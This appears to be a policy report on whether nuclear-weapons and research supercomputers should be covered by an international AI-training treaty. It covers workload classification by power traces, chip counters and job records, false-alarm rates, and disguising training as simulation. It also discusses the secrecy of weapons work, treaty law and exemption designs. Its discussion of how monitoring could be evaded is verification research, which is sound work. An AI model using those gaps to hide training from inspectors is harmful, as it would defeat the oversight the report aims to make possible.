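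Limited memory per chip makes training programs harder to write and somewhat slower, but it doesn't rule out any model that the machine has the speed to train. According to Vooturi and colleagues, training takes at least 16 bytes for each weight: 2 for the weight, 2 for its proposed adjustment, 4 for a more precise copy and 8 for running averages that steady the process. A model of 7 billion weights therefore needs at least 112 GB. Each half of an Aurora chip, which programs treat as a separate processor, has 64 GB, and a LineShine processor has only 32 GB of fast memory, so developers have to split even a modest model across processors. El Capitan has about 5,800 terabytes in total, while a trillion-weight model needs 24 terabytes, according to the 2023 work on Frontier.

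Skill matters as well. Apertus used more computation than DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B are estimated to have used, but Hernández-Cano and colleagues compare it mainly with other fully open models, whose data and code anyone can inspect. Its developers also used only text whose owners had not opted out, a restriction that a secret project might not follow.

Better methods would help scientific machines catch up with past AI models much faster than with current ones. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, matching the largest runs of 2025 would take about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP a year later. El Capitan could do that in about three months at half of peak, and the 10,000-chip machine in thirteen months. This assumes that the government knew the improved methods, which companies mostly keep to themselves, and could pause its stockpile calculations in the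 meantime. Under a loose agreement to monitor only the most advanced AI, a model a year or more behind might not matter. Under the MIRI draft, which would freeze training far below the level of 2025, such a model would be among the most capable trained since the agreement began.

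## Telling simulation from training by observation

A use test would leave a scientific machine alone as long as inspectors could see that nobody was training a large model on it. The owner could keep the machine's fast links and processors and run as many simulations as it liked. The laboratories would prefer this to slower links or an FP64-only rule, because it would not limit their ordinary work. It would also cover a machine like Alps, which trained Apertus while other scientists kept using it.

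Inspectors would have to rely on workload classification, which means using power draw, chip counters or job records to infer what kind of program a machine is running. Researchers have had good results with this, but mostly on eight chips or fewer.

### What inspectors could watch

Job records are the easiest source of evidence. The scheduler, the program that runs the queue, records who ran each job, on which nodes and for how long, so an inspector can calculate the most arithmetic the job could have done. Each of El Capitan's chips does at most about 980 trillion FP16 operations per second, so a job there needs at least 2,800 chip-hours to reach 10^22 FLOP, the level at which monitoring begins under the MIRI draft.

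The records are much less informative about the program itself. *Catch Me If You Can* (Copos and Peisert, 2020) points out that they often contain only an undescriptive name such as "a.out", which some compilers use by default.

Chip counters give more detail. Modern GPUs record how busy their parts are, how much memory they use and how hot they get. Some counters give the share of time that the FP64, FP32, FP16 and matrix units are active. A chip that spends nearly all its time in FP64 is probably not training a language model. Heavy use of the shorter formats is weaker evidence of training, because weather models now run in FP32 and emulated FP64 would probably use the same short-format units as AI. The owner's software reads the counters, so inspectors would need some assurance that nobody had altered the readings.

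Power draw is harder for the owner to misreport, because an inspector can measure it with a separate sensor on the supply cable. It also depends strongly on the program. According to *Literature Study on Operational Data Analytics Frameworks in Large-scale Computing Infrastructures* (2026), the operators of Summit, Oak Ridge's former flagship, found that program behaviour best explained the whole machine's power consumption.

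Network traffic may be the best clue on a large machine, because simulation nodes mostly exchange data with their neighbours, while training nodes mostly exchange it with the whole group. Some simulations, such as the turbulence program on LineShine, break this pattern. The two most relevant studies, both from 2026, did not measure traffic between nodes.

### The cycle of a training run

Each training batch has a forward pass through the network, a backward pass that finds how each weight should change, and a weight update that applies the changes. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, rely on the backward pass taking about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Training on a given amount of text therefore takes about three times as much energy as running a finished model on it. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification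 with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found the weight update the easiest phase to recognise. It moves a lot of data but does little arithmetic, so the chip mostly waits for memory and the power draw dips briefly.

Simulations also have a cycle, because they repeat the same time step. In the earlier example of a node like El Capitan's, a simulation step took 85 milliseconds and a training step took 3.4 seconds. A sensor taking one reading per second could follow the training cycle, but the simulation would look like a steady load. But other simulations take several seconds per step, and their power draw may also dip while nodes wait for data from their neighbours.

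The energy argument only separates training from running a finished model. That comparison suits a commercial data centre, where the legitimate work is mostly answering users. On a scientific machine, the legitimate work is mostly simulation, which can use any amount of energy per step, so inspectors would have to rely on the shape of the signal.

### Tests on a few chips

Copos and Peisert did their experiments between 2015 and 2017 to help supercomputer centres catch users who misuse machines, for example to mine digital currency. They measured the current drawn by a rack of 36 nodes at Lawrence Berkeley while it ran scientific test programs, 50 times each. Their classifier identified three of the programs every time. It identified another, which solves large systems of equations, only 3 per cent of the time, because its current was much like that of two other programs. The classifier could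 identify only programs it had been trained on, which is a problem if the programs are secret.

*The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) published labelled records of 3,430 jobs from a university cluster and invited others to classify them. Every labelled job trained a neural network, and the task was to tell 26 types of network apart. The paper's best method was right 93 per cent of the time, using one minute of data from the middle of each job. The challenge helped to establish that chip readings carry information about the program, but it did not test whether they can separate AI from simulation.

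Rahman and Tajdari did include other kinds of work. They ran 162 workloads on nine models of NVIDIA chip, from a laptop GPU to the data-centre B200, for a total of 1,404 runs. Once a second they read nine counters that any recent NVIDIA chip provides without slowing down, including power, temperature, clock speed and memory use. Rahman works at MIRI, whose draft treaty depends on this kind of monitoring.

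They cut the readings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 features for each, such as the average power and how closely the signal repeated itself a few seconds later. A random forest of 400 decision trees then classified each window. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features, and the forest combines the trees' results. The classifier was right about whether a chip was training a model 98.2 per cent of the time. It detected 98.9 per cent of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of everything else as training.

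Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current sensor around the power cable of a single NVIDIA H200 instead of using the chip's own counters. They recorded 930 five-second traces, at ten million readings per second, from 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. A random forest sorted the traces into training, running a finished model, and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, including for language models it had not seen before. Always answering "training" would have scored 55 per cent. Accuracy was still about 95 per cent when they kept only one reading in 256, so inspectors might be able to use much cheaper sensors.

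The two samples contained far more AI than anything else:

| Study | Training | Running a finished model | Non-AI work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari (runs) | 867 | 352 | 185, of which 65 scientific |
| Gargiulo and Kulp (traces) | 510 | 170 | 250 |

In both studies, accuracy fell when the operator disguised training as other work.

### From eight chips to 45,000

Neither 2026 study included the AMD, Intel or Chinese processors used in the four largest machines. Only JUPITER has chips of the same make and generation as some of those tested.

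It is hard to predict how well the method would work on other chips. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier was right more than 99 per cent of the time when they trained it on eight of their chip models and tested it on the ninth. When they trained it on a single consumer chip and tested it on data-centre chips, accuracy often fell below 50 per cent, although all the chips came from the same company. A classifier for El Capitan would therefore need examples from El Capitan's own chips, and one for LineShine would need examples from a processor that probably only the Chinese government and its contractors can supply.

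The sensors would also have to change. Gargiulo and Kulp tested a type of H200 that is a card with its own power cable. El Capitan's processors draw power through the circuit board, and each package contains both CPU and GPU cores, so measuring a package's power would combine the power use of both.

*Minos* (Jain, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on AMD hardware. The researchers recorded power on the MI300X, a GPU-only relative of El Capitan's chip, and grouped 18 programs by power draw, including language models, simulations and simulations supplemented with AI. They aimed to help operators save power, so they did not try to separate AI from science, and programs from different fields behaved alike. The simulations also varied. LSMS, which calculates the properties of materials, left the GPU almost idle most of the time because only one of its steps runs there. An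 inspector could easily distinguish LSMS from training, but a simulation that kept the GPU fully busy would be harder to distinguish.

Rahman and Tajdari also worked at a much smaller scale, using at most eight chips in one server, whereas El Capitan has 45,000 in more than 11,000 nodes. They expect training across many servers to remain distinctive because it requires so much communication between them. That seems reasonable if the alternative is running a chatbot, but large simulations require heavy communication too.

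The scientific programs in the tests were also simple. Rahman and Tajdari's examples are Fourier transforms, which split a signal into its frequencies, and simulations of bodies that attract each other. Most of Gargiulo and Kulp's 25 non-AI workloads are single operations such as sorting a list or multiplying matrices, and one is an idle chip. A weapons or climate simulation runs many such operations in turn, waits for other nodes in between, and may produce a signal that resembles none of them.

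### False alarms among 10,000 simulations

If inspectors applied Rahman and Tajdari's classifier to 10,000 simulation jobs, it would flag 306 of them as training at its false-alarm rate of 3.06 per cent. If the machine had also run ten real training jobs, the classifier would probably catch them all, but 97 per cent of the flags would still be false. Inspectors would have to ask what program each flagged job was running, and a weapons laboratory may not be free to tell them.

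The true rate for simulations could be lower than 3.06 per cent, because 352 of the 537 runs that were not training involved running a finished model, which probably looks more like training than most simulations do. But 65 scientific runs are too few to establish a low rate. Even if the classifier had made no mistakes on them, a true rate of up to about 4.6 per cent would still be plausible, by the rule of thumb of dividing three by the sample size, and that rate would mean 460 flags.

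The estimate of 306 flags also depends on the assumption that the error rate for a 30-second window applies to a whole job. At that rate, about 44 of the 1,440 windows in a 12-hour job would look like training. If these errors were scattered at random, inspectors could ignore any job with only a few flagged windows, and false alarms would almost disappear. But if certain programs looked like training throughout, they would be flagged every time they ran.

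The alarms might still be manageable. Copos and Peisert cite surveys in which 10 to 50 programs account for 60 to 80 per cent of a centre's work. A few programs could therefore cause most of the alarms, and inspectors could examine each of them once.

### Records from a working supercomputer

Supercomputer centres already collect much of the data that such a system would need. The Jülich centre that runs JUPITER produces detailed reports on individual jobs. *Energy-aware operation of HPC systems in Germany* (2024), a survey of German centres, describes machine learning on such data as feasible but challenging, because jobs vary widely in length and size.

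In *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data*, Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) studied real jobs on a much larger scale, using a month of readings from Perlmutter, a machine at Lawrence Berkeley with 7,168 NVIDIA A100 chips that runs both AI and simulation. The system read the chip counters every ten seconds. The readings had no job numbers, so Cankur and colleagues matched them to the scheduler's records by node and time, yielding data on 75,703 jobs.

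They sorted the jobs by number format and by whether the arithmetic units or the memory limited their speed, without trying to separate AI from simulation. For the second, they divided the operations a chip performed by the bytes it read from or wrote to memory. A low ratio means that the arithmetic units were waiting for data, which was the case for 81 per cent of jobs.

This ratio would be a poor test for training. Rahman and Tajdari calculated a similar ratio for 286 ways of running AI models without training them, and 101 of the results fell within the range typical of training, so their classifier also uses changes over time.

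The Perlmutter data are more useful for showing how many jobs inspectors could ignore. About 85 per cent of the jobs ran on a single node of four chips. The queue limits jobs to 48 hours, so each of these used at most 192 chip-hours, far below the 2,800 that 10^22 FLOP would take on El Capitan's faster chips. If all the jobs were simulations, a false-alarm rate of 3.06 per cent would produce about 2,300 false alarms in the month. Checking only the 11,520 larger jobs would reduce this to about 350.

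The same filter would limit the number of alarms on El Capitan. The whole machine supplies 1.08 million chip-hours a day, enough for about 380 jobs of 2,800 chip-hours each, so inspectors would see at most about a dozen false flags a day. But they could not judge each job separately, because a long training run normally spans many queued jobs. They would have to add up the chip-hours of each project, including projects run by the centre's own staff, whose jobs Cankur and colleagues left out.

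### Simulations with AI inside them

Mixed jobs cause more trouble than false alarms because "simulation" and "training" can both be correct labels. There are at least three kinds. In the flame simulation mentioned earlier, a trained neural network replaces part of the calculation, so the chips alternate between ordinary arithmetic and forward passes. Other programs train a network while the simulation runs, using its output as training data. AERIS, the weather model on Aurora, does the work of a simulation but is entirely a neural network.

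A classifier should pass the flame simulation, because it updates no weights. But the 2026 tests included few such programs, so the error rate on them is unknown. The classifier should flag AERIS, a weather model, and inspectors would then have to decide whether such a model matters under the agreement.

Programs that train as they simulate are the hardest to classify, because inspectors could not rely on what a job does most of the time. Suppose a job used all of El Capitan for a day and spent a tenth of that time training a network at half of peak speed. It would perform about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP of training, 19 times the level at which the MIRI draft requires approval. Nine-tenths of its windows would still look like simulation, so a rule that ignored jobs with few flagged windows could miss it.

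Inspectors could instead add up the operations in all the windows that look like training, but the total would include the classifier's false alarms. A day of pure simulation has 2,880 windows of 30 seconds, and at a false-alarm rate of 3.06 per cent, about 88 of them would be labelled as training. If inspectors applied each label to the whole machine, such a day on El Capitan would appear to include 5.8 × 10^22 FLOP of training, almost six times the level for approval.

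The error matters much less if the limit is higher. The same false windows would take more than two weeks to reach 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI draft's upper limit, and almost five years to reach 10^26. With today's accuracy, a use test could therefore support an agreement that restricted only the largest training runs, if the classifier worked as well on the laboratories' chips as on NVIDIA's. Under the MIRI limits, inspectors would often have to look inside the job.

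## What the laboratories would need to keep secret

Many jobs on El Capitan are calculations about nuclear warheads, and no weapons laboratory could let a foreign inspector examine them freely. But most of what governments would have to declare under the MIRI draft is much less revealing, and the laboratories have already published a good deal of it.

### Why weapons laboratories simulate

For decades the United States checked its warheads by exploding some of them underground. It stopped in 1992 and launched the Stockpile Stewardship Program in 1995 to replace the tests. The government's supercomputing programme for weapons dates from the same period, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA and Livermore Lab achieve milestone with El Capitan* (2024). In 1996 negotiators finished the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear explosions of any size.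 The United States signed it but has never ratified it. *Introducing El Capitan* (2024), an article in Livermore's magazine Science & Technology Review, calls high-performance computing an essential part of stewardship in the decades since the treaty.

Warheads change as explosives and plastics break down, metals corrode, and factories replace old parts with new ones made by different methods. Without nuclear tests, engineers have to calculate whether an altered warhead would still work. Their simulations have to model several processes at once, as chemical explosives squeeze a metal core, the core starts a chain reaction, and radiation carries the energy to other parts. Designers check the results against records of past nuclear tests and against laboratory experiments. Some of these experiments take place at the National Ignition Facility, Livermore's giant laser, which provides data on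 materials under extreme conditions (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2026).

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Scaling El Capitan* (2025) lists three uses for the extra speed: better physics, finer three-dimensional grids, and large ensembles (sets of runs with slightly different inputs). If manufacturing tolerances allow a part to be slightly thicker or thinner than its drawing, designers can simulate the same explosion hundreds of times with different thicknesses and see how much the result varies. Rob Neely, who directs weapons simulation at Livermore, also wants to include environmental conditions and "abnormal and hostile environments", according to Nextgov's *El Capitan supercomputer is ready to handle nuclear stockpile and AI workflows* (2025).

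El Capitan is the only one of the five largest machines whose owner says it does classified work. It spent its first months on an unclassified network, and *El Capitan Readiness L2 Summary* (LeGendre and Bertsch, 2025) reports that it moved to the classified one in March 2025. Tuolumne, its unclassified sibling, remains available for open science. Chinese officials mention only civil uses for LineShine.

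### India's objection

Some governments argued during the test-ban talks that simulation would let the nuclear powers go on improving their weapons. In June 1995 Indonesia proposed a ban on all nuclear testing, including laboratory tests and simulations, according to *Unfinished Business*, a history of the negotiations from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR). India's narrower text would have banned any release of nuclear energy caused by compressing nuclear material. Computer simulation releases no nuclear energy, so this text would have allowed it. Western diplomats derided the text anyway, and none of them answered India's invitation to improve it.

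In January 1996 India's negotiator, Arundhati Ghose, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that the nuclear test-ban treaty must leave no loophole for refining weapons, "either explosive based or non-explosive based" (United Nations' *Disarmament Conference Hears Further Calls for Rapid Conclusion of Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* (1996)). By August she was naming computer simulation among the technologies that would lead to a fourth generation of nuclear weapons (United Nations' *Many Countries, Despite Concerns, Could Accept Draft Test-Ban Treaty* (1996)). According to Outlook India's *The scope of CTBT*, India wanted negotiators to drop the word "explosion" from the ban, which would have extended it to simulation. Pakistan also thought the scope too narrow, but it accepted the treaty because it expected even a limited ban to hold back new types of weapon.

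The General Assembly approved the text in September by 158 votes to 3. India's ambassador to the UN, Prakash Shah, said afterwards that almost every non-aligned country in the debate had shared India's objection to non-explosive testing (United Nations' *Press Conference Sponsored by India* (1996)). He may have overstated this, since he was defending a vote that few countries joined. According to a record of the Conference on Disarmament, the United States had argued that the draft was fully consistent with nuclear disarmament, to which the Non-Proliferation Treaty already committed its members.

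Later events partly support India's argument. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2024) writes that El Capitan will be used to modernise weapons as well as maintain old ones, and it names two warheads under development, the W87-1 and the W93. But designers have no test records for checking a simulation of a radically new weapon, so they have good reason to stay close to designs they tested before 1992. Simulation is therefore probably much more useful for refining known weapons than for inventing new ones.

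The objection matters for a cluster threshold because the states that raised it would be asked to accept secrecy around the same computers. The test ban covers only explosions, so its inspectors have no reason to visit a computer hall. A cluster threshold would give outsiders a reason to visit, and if a weapons laboratory refused them, some governments would suspect it of hiding the work they had tried to ban.

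### What each kind of disclosure would reveal

The table goes from the least to the most sensitive disclosure, using El Capitan as the example.

| Disclosure | Already public | What it would add |
|---|---|---|
| Site and capacity | Yes | Almost nothing |
| Hardware inventory | Chip type, chip count and network | Serial numbers, spare parts, changes over time |
| Job sizes and timing | Only for early 2025, before the classified work | The pace and detail of weapons calculations |
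| Power traces | Average draw on LINPACK, about 30 megawatts | Perhaps the kind of calculation and its stages |
| Code and data in memory | No | Weapon designs |

**Site and capacity.** Livermore publicises where its El Capitan machine is and how fast it runs. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Road to El Capitan*, a booklet for general readers, gives the machine's peak speed and compares its design with Frontier's. The locations of several of China's national supercomputing centres are also public, because US officials have published their street addresses in sanctions notices. insideHPC's *TOP500* reported in November 2025 that China was known to have several exascale-class systems but no longer took part in the ranking. Declaring a machine that its owner has never announced, however, would reveal that it exists, how fast it is and where it is. The owner would lose something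 real by disclosing this, but the main purpose of a register is to find undeclared machines.

**Hardware inventory.** Most of what the MIRI draft's register would contain is already public for the big machines. Livermore has even allowed such details to be published about Lynx, a smaller new cluster for the weapons programme. Lynx has 952 nodes with Intel Xeon processors and a 400-gigabit network, according to *Cornelis Networks Deploys Lynx Supercomputing Cluster at LLNL* (Jamison, 2026). For LineShine, *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (Weng, 2026) gives the total number of cores, cores per processor and clock speed.

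The register would newly disclose serial numbers, where available, and these can be used to estimate how many chips a factory has made. Allied statisticians estimated German tank production this way in the Second World War, using serial numbers from captured tanks. If a factory numbers its products in order from 1, and an observer sees *k* of them with *m* as the highest number, a good estimate of the total is *m* + *m*/*k* − 1. Ten chips with a highest number of 90,000 would suggest a total of about 99,000. A register of all 45,360 processors in LineShine would make the estimate very precise, and US officials would very much like to know how many such chips China can make. But the manufacturer could easily prevent this by assigning numbers at random, which would identify each chip just as well.

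Regular updates could also help a saboteur. Scher and colleagues would require 14 days' notice before any transfer of AI chips, so anyone who saw the notices would know when replacement parts were on their way to a weapons laboratory. Owners would also need permission to destroy broken chips, and inspectors would oversee the destruction. A weapons laboratory would normally want to control the disposal of any part that had handled secret data. The memory in El Capitan's processors loses its contents when the power goes off, so a dead chip probably contains little, but the laboratory would want to confirm that before outsiders came near it.

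**Job sizes and timing.** LeGendre and Bertsch chart the number of jobs on El Capitan by size from 1 January to 16 March 2025, just before classified work began. They wrote their report to show that the machine was ready to move to that work, so the end date is only weak evidence that Livermore treats later figures as secret. But readers could learn something about weapons work from later figures.

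Job size indicates how finely the laboratory can resolve a problem. LeGendre and Bertsch describe an unclassified run that used a code called Ares to simulate how materials mix as they are squeezed inwards. It had 97.5 billion cells on 2,048 nodes, or about 48 million per node. If an inspector saw a secret job of the same kind on 8,192 nodes, the same density would mean about 390 billion cells, each about 37 per cent narrower for a problem of the same size. The inspector could estimate the resolution only roughly, because other codes need more or less memory per cell, and would not learn what was being simulated.

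The timing of jobs might reveal more. A sudden run of very large jobs could mean that engineers had found a fault in a deployed warhead or that a new one was close to certification, and an adversary would like to know about either. But inspectors need the size and length of each job to work out how much training it could have contained, so this is the least sensitive disclosure on which their needs conflict with the laboratory's.

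**Power traces.** A classifier like Copos and Peisert's needs earlier power traces of the programs it is meant to recognise, and a foreign intelligence service could record some for programs that run on El Capitan. Livermore's acceptance tests for the machine included Quicksilver and Kripke, which calculate how particles travel through matter, and PENNANT, which simulates fluid motion. These programs are open, and AMD sells the same processor to other customers. By comparing their traces with that of a secret job, the service might be able to estimate how much of the job's time went on fluid motion and how much on particles.

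How well this would work is uncertain, because the published experiments did not try to reconstruct unknown programs. Much depends on how often the sensor takes a reading. An adversary would learn about as much from a monthly total as from an electricity bill. Gargiulo and Kulp's sensor took ten million readings per second, and a laboratory would be right to worry about readings that frequent.

**Code and data in memory.** A weapons simulation starts from an input file that describes the shapes and materials of the warhead, so an inspector who could read a node's memory could learn the design. Scher and colleagues list rerunning a declared job as one way for the technical body to confirm that the owner had described it truthfully. To rerun a weapons simulation, the body would need both the program and its input, which would reveal the design.

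The laboratory's AI models would be sensitive too. Livermore's plans for El Capitan include AI assistants "trained on classified data". Language models can reproduce parts of their training text, so the assistants' weights would have to stay secret. If training one took enough computation to need approval under the MIRI draft, the technical body could also test the finished model, at its own facilities or on a monitored cluster. The programs that inspectors had most reason to examine would then be among the laboratory's most sensitive.

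### Legal limits on inspectors

Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges the five states it recognises as nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone, and not to help any other state make them. Scher and colleagues quote it as a model for the opening commitment in their own draft, but it would also restrict their inspectors. Article I doesn't mention information or computers, but warhead design data would clearly help a state build a warhead, so the United States could not show the contents of El Capitan's memory to an inspector from Germany or Brazil. The same restriction would apply to an inspector from India, which has nuclear weapons but counts as a non-nuclear-weapon state under the treaty because it had not exploded one before 1967.

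Article I is less of an obstacle to an inspector from China, because its ban on assistance is meant to prevent new nuclear powers and China already is one. China would also be the state most eager to check El Capitan, and the MIRI draft would let it make its own checks as well as rely on the technical body's. But national secrecy law would keep a Chinese inspector out.

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called restricted data, which covers "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons". Such data is secret even if no official has looked at it, so the output of a weapons simulation is secret as soon as the machine produces it. US law allows the government to share such data with other states only under special agreements, such as the one it has had with Britain since 1958. Chinese officials could likewise refuse inspectors under China's own state secrets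 law.

None of this prevents a government from declaring a machine's site, speed or number of chips, as Livermore's publications show. It is less clear whether a government could declare job sizes and power traces. "Concerning" is a broad word, and a cautious official could argue that the length of a weapons calculation is data concerning weapons. But the act lets officials release data if the release would cause no harm, so the United States could settle that question alone. Changing Article I would be much harder, because states have not amended the Non-Proliferation Treaty since it took effect in 1970. Negotiators would do better to assume that inspectors from most countries will never see the code or the data, whatever the new agreement says.

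### Sanctions and the Chinese centres

China has a further reason to be careful about declaring its machines. The US Commerce Department has put most of China's national supercomputing centres on its Entity List of foreign organisations to which exporters may not sell controlled goods without a licence.

| Date | Organisations | Stated reason | Licence applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 February 2015 | Centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin; National University of Defense Technology | Use of US parts in Tianhe machines "believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities" | Case by case |
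| 8 April 2021 | Centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou; three chip designers | Buying US goods while supporting China's military, its modernisation or its programmes for weapons of mass destruction | Presumption of denial |

The reason given in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) comes close to describing what the United States does on its own machines. The bureau's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) is vaguer. It gives the same explanation for all seven organisations, with the parts joined by "and/or", so it doesn't show what the Shenzhen centre, which now runs LineShine, was supposed to have done. Officials need only "reasonable cause to believe" that an organisation is acting against US interests, which is well short of proof.

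Chinese machines led the TOP500 in 2010, from 2013 to 2015 and from 2016 to 2017. LineShine's first place in June 2026 was China's first since then (Xin, *China's LineShine beats US El Capitan in Top500 supercomputer rankings*, 2026). Xinhua's *Tech curbs fail to stop China's supercomputing rise* (2026) presents LineShine as a product of the sanctions. The centre has since been fairly open about the machine. In Xinhua's *China's LineShine tops supercomputer ranking with all-CPU architecture* (2026), a Shenzhen computing official said LineShine's uses include ocean science, drug discovery, brain research and running large AI models. The state press also treats the ranking as a matter of national pride, as in People's Daily Online's *LineShine's repeat TOP500 win highlights China's homegrown tech strength* (2026).

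Publicity may have drawn sanctions to some Chinese centres, but keeping quiet was not much protection. The 2015 listing came while Tianhe-2 was the fastest machine in the world, and the Wuxi centre, home of the later leader Sunway TaihuLight, was listed in 2021. But the centres in Jinan and Zhengzhou were also listed, though they never led the ranking, and Shenzhen was listed five years before LineShine appeared. A centre that already faces a presumption of denial and has a domestic chip supplier also risks little by announcing a machine, which may help to explain why China was willing to announce LineShine.

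The danger is greater for organisations that are not yet on the list. A detailed register would show any American chips that a centre had obtained despite export controls, and it could lead officials to the companies behind its Chinese chips. The United States would help oversee the technical body that received the register, so US officials would probably see the entries. In return, Scher and colleagues propose a presumption of approval for sales of AI chips between members. US policy towards the Shenzhen centre is the opposite, and China would presumably want to know which policy would apply before it declared anything.

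### The register as a list of targets

Scher and colleagues state that gathering chips in declared facilities would also limit a government's ability to break the agreement before others could react, because consolidated clusters are "easier to surveil and disable if necessary". If there were credible evidence that a state was developing superintelligence, other members could sabotage its computers, seize them or, as a last resort, destroy them by military force. Members would also agree not to treat such an attack as a provocation if it met the draft's conditions.

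A nuclear power would be very unlikely to keep that promise if the target were a weapons laboratory. Its leaders might take the strike for the start of an attack on their nuclear forces, and they would have only minutes or hours to decide. El Capitan is a less urgent target than a missile, though, because destroying it would disable no warheads and would only make the stockpile harder to certify over the following years.

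States have also exchanged more dangerous information than this. Under the 1991 START I treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave each other the coordinates and site diagrams of their strategic weapons in a classified agreement. The precedent is encouraging, but it involved only two governments, which already had thousands of warheads aimed at each other's sites. An international body would have more staff and more places from which the register could leak.

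The register would add little to what an attacker needs for an air strike on Livermore, whose location is public. It would be more useful for sabotage. Stuxnet, the program that destroyed Iranian centrifuges in about 2010, relied on detailed knowledge of the equipment that controlled them. An up-to-date list of a laboratory's chips and network hardware would help an attacker in a similar way. The register would also reveal the location of an exascale machine that China has never announced.

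## The case for exemption and its limits

The simplest way to protect a laboratory's secrets is to leave its machine out of the agreement. The argument for doing so, which could apply to civil machines as well, has four premises:

1. Scientific supercomputers mainly run simulations.
2. They add little to the risk that the agreement aims to reduce.
3. Inspecting them would expose military secrets or make civil research less open.
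4. Governments should not inspect a machine if inspection costs more than it gains.

If all four are true, governments should exempt the machines.

### Objections to the premises

Scientific machines probably spend most of their time on simulation, although few centres publish figures. But a forbidden training run needs very little of a large machine's time. A run of 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI draft's upper limit, would take less than 1 per cent of a year on Alps, the Swiss machine that trained Apertus. Supporters of an exemption could reply that it need only cover the part of a machine that does simulation. Jean Zay in France, for example, has a separate section of H100s, which inspectors could monitor while leaving the rest alone. This works where the hardware is separate. El Capitan and JUPITER have the same chips in every node, so somebody would have to check that the exempt nodes were running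 simulations, which is the check the exemption was supposed to avoid.

The premise about risk is right if the comparison is with today's AI industry. El Capitan has about 4 per cent of the capacity of the leading AI site, so a government that wanted a leading model would train it elsewhere. The MIRI draft would change the comparison, because inspectors would monitor every other cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. An exempt El Capitan would be almost 2,800 times as large as the biggest cluster anyone else could lawfully run unmonitored, which would make it very valuable to a government that wanted to cheat.

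The best reply is that cheating also requires skilled researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research they want to restrict, so interviews and whistleblowers could expose a secret project. This check is hardest to apply at weapons laboratories, which already employ AI specialists and would not let foreign inspectors question staff freely about classified work. The case for exemption is stronger under a looser agreement. If the limit were 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about the size of the largest runs of 2025, El Capitan would need more than a year of uninterrupted training to reach it.

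Inspection would put far more secrets at risk on some machines than on others. El Capitan's owners could not let inspectors read the code and data in its memory, but this is a reason to rule out only that kind of inspection. JUPITER and Alps hold far fewer secrets, because their users generally publish their results.

The main worry at the open centres is delay. Under the MIRI draft, the owner would have to report any training run above 10^22 FLOP in advance, along with all its code and data, and wait for written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site. A hospital might refuse to put patient records on such a machine, and a small research group might lose its place in the queue. As a milder remedy than exemption, the draft would let the technical body authorise carve-outs for safe activities, such as medical technology, either by presuming approval for runs between the two limits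 or by allowing supervised runs above the upper one. The draft also leaves application-specific research, including climate modelling and materials science, unrestricted. A weather model like AERIS could probably go ahead while inspectors still saw what else the machine was doing.

Judging each machine by its own benefits and drawbacks also leaves out how other governments would react. If the United States exempted El Capitan, China would expect the same for its own machines, including any it has never announced. Scher and colleagues already expect each country to assume the other is hiding chips, and an exemption would give both a legal place to hide them.

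Supporters can answer that an agreement with a gap may be better than none. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, greatly reduced radioactive fallout. It did not ban underground tests, which Scher and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of detecting them. But the United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more than half of their tests after signing the treaty, and they did so underground. An exemption for laboratories could similarly move forbidden training into them.

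### Exemption by owner, purpose or size

Governments could define exempt machines by owner, stated purpose, or size. The table applies these definitions to five machines from the TOP500 top ten. Capacities are FP16 figures, and the last column assumes that training reaches a third of peak performance, about what the Apertus team achieved on Alps.

| Machine | Owner | Public owner? | Declared purpose | H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
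|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | US Department of Energy | Yes | Weapons simulation | 44,600 | 19 hours |
| JUPITER | EuroHPC and Jülich | Yes | Research, including AI | 23,500 | 1.5 days |
| Eagle | Microsoft | No | Whatever customers run | 14,400 | 2.4 days |
| HPC7 | Eni | In part | Industrial computing | 13,600 | 2.6 days |
| Alps | Swiss National Supercomputing Centre | Yes | Research, including AI | 10,800 | 3.3 days |

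An exemption for publicly owned machines would cover El Capitan, JUPITER and Alps but not Eagle. Eni's HPC7 is harder to place because the Italian state owns roughly 30 per cent of the company. Negotiators would have to set a minimum public share, and a low one would favour countries with many state-owned companies. A Chinese state-owned company, for example, could claim the exemption for an AI cluster, while most of the largest American clusters would not qualify because private companies own them.

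Ownership can also change on paper alone. Microsoft could, for example, sell Eagle to a national laboratory and lease it back the same day. The US Bureau of Industry and Security faced a similar problem when it wrote the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), an export rule for AI chips usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The bureau noted that one party may own a data centre, another may own the chips inside it, and others may provide security or use the machine. Under the rule's main approval scheme for data centres, the owner of the chips had to apply, and any separate operator needed an approval too. An exemption based on ownership would need rules at least as careful, and they would probably have to cover users as well.

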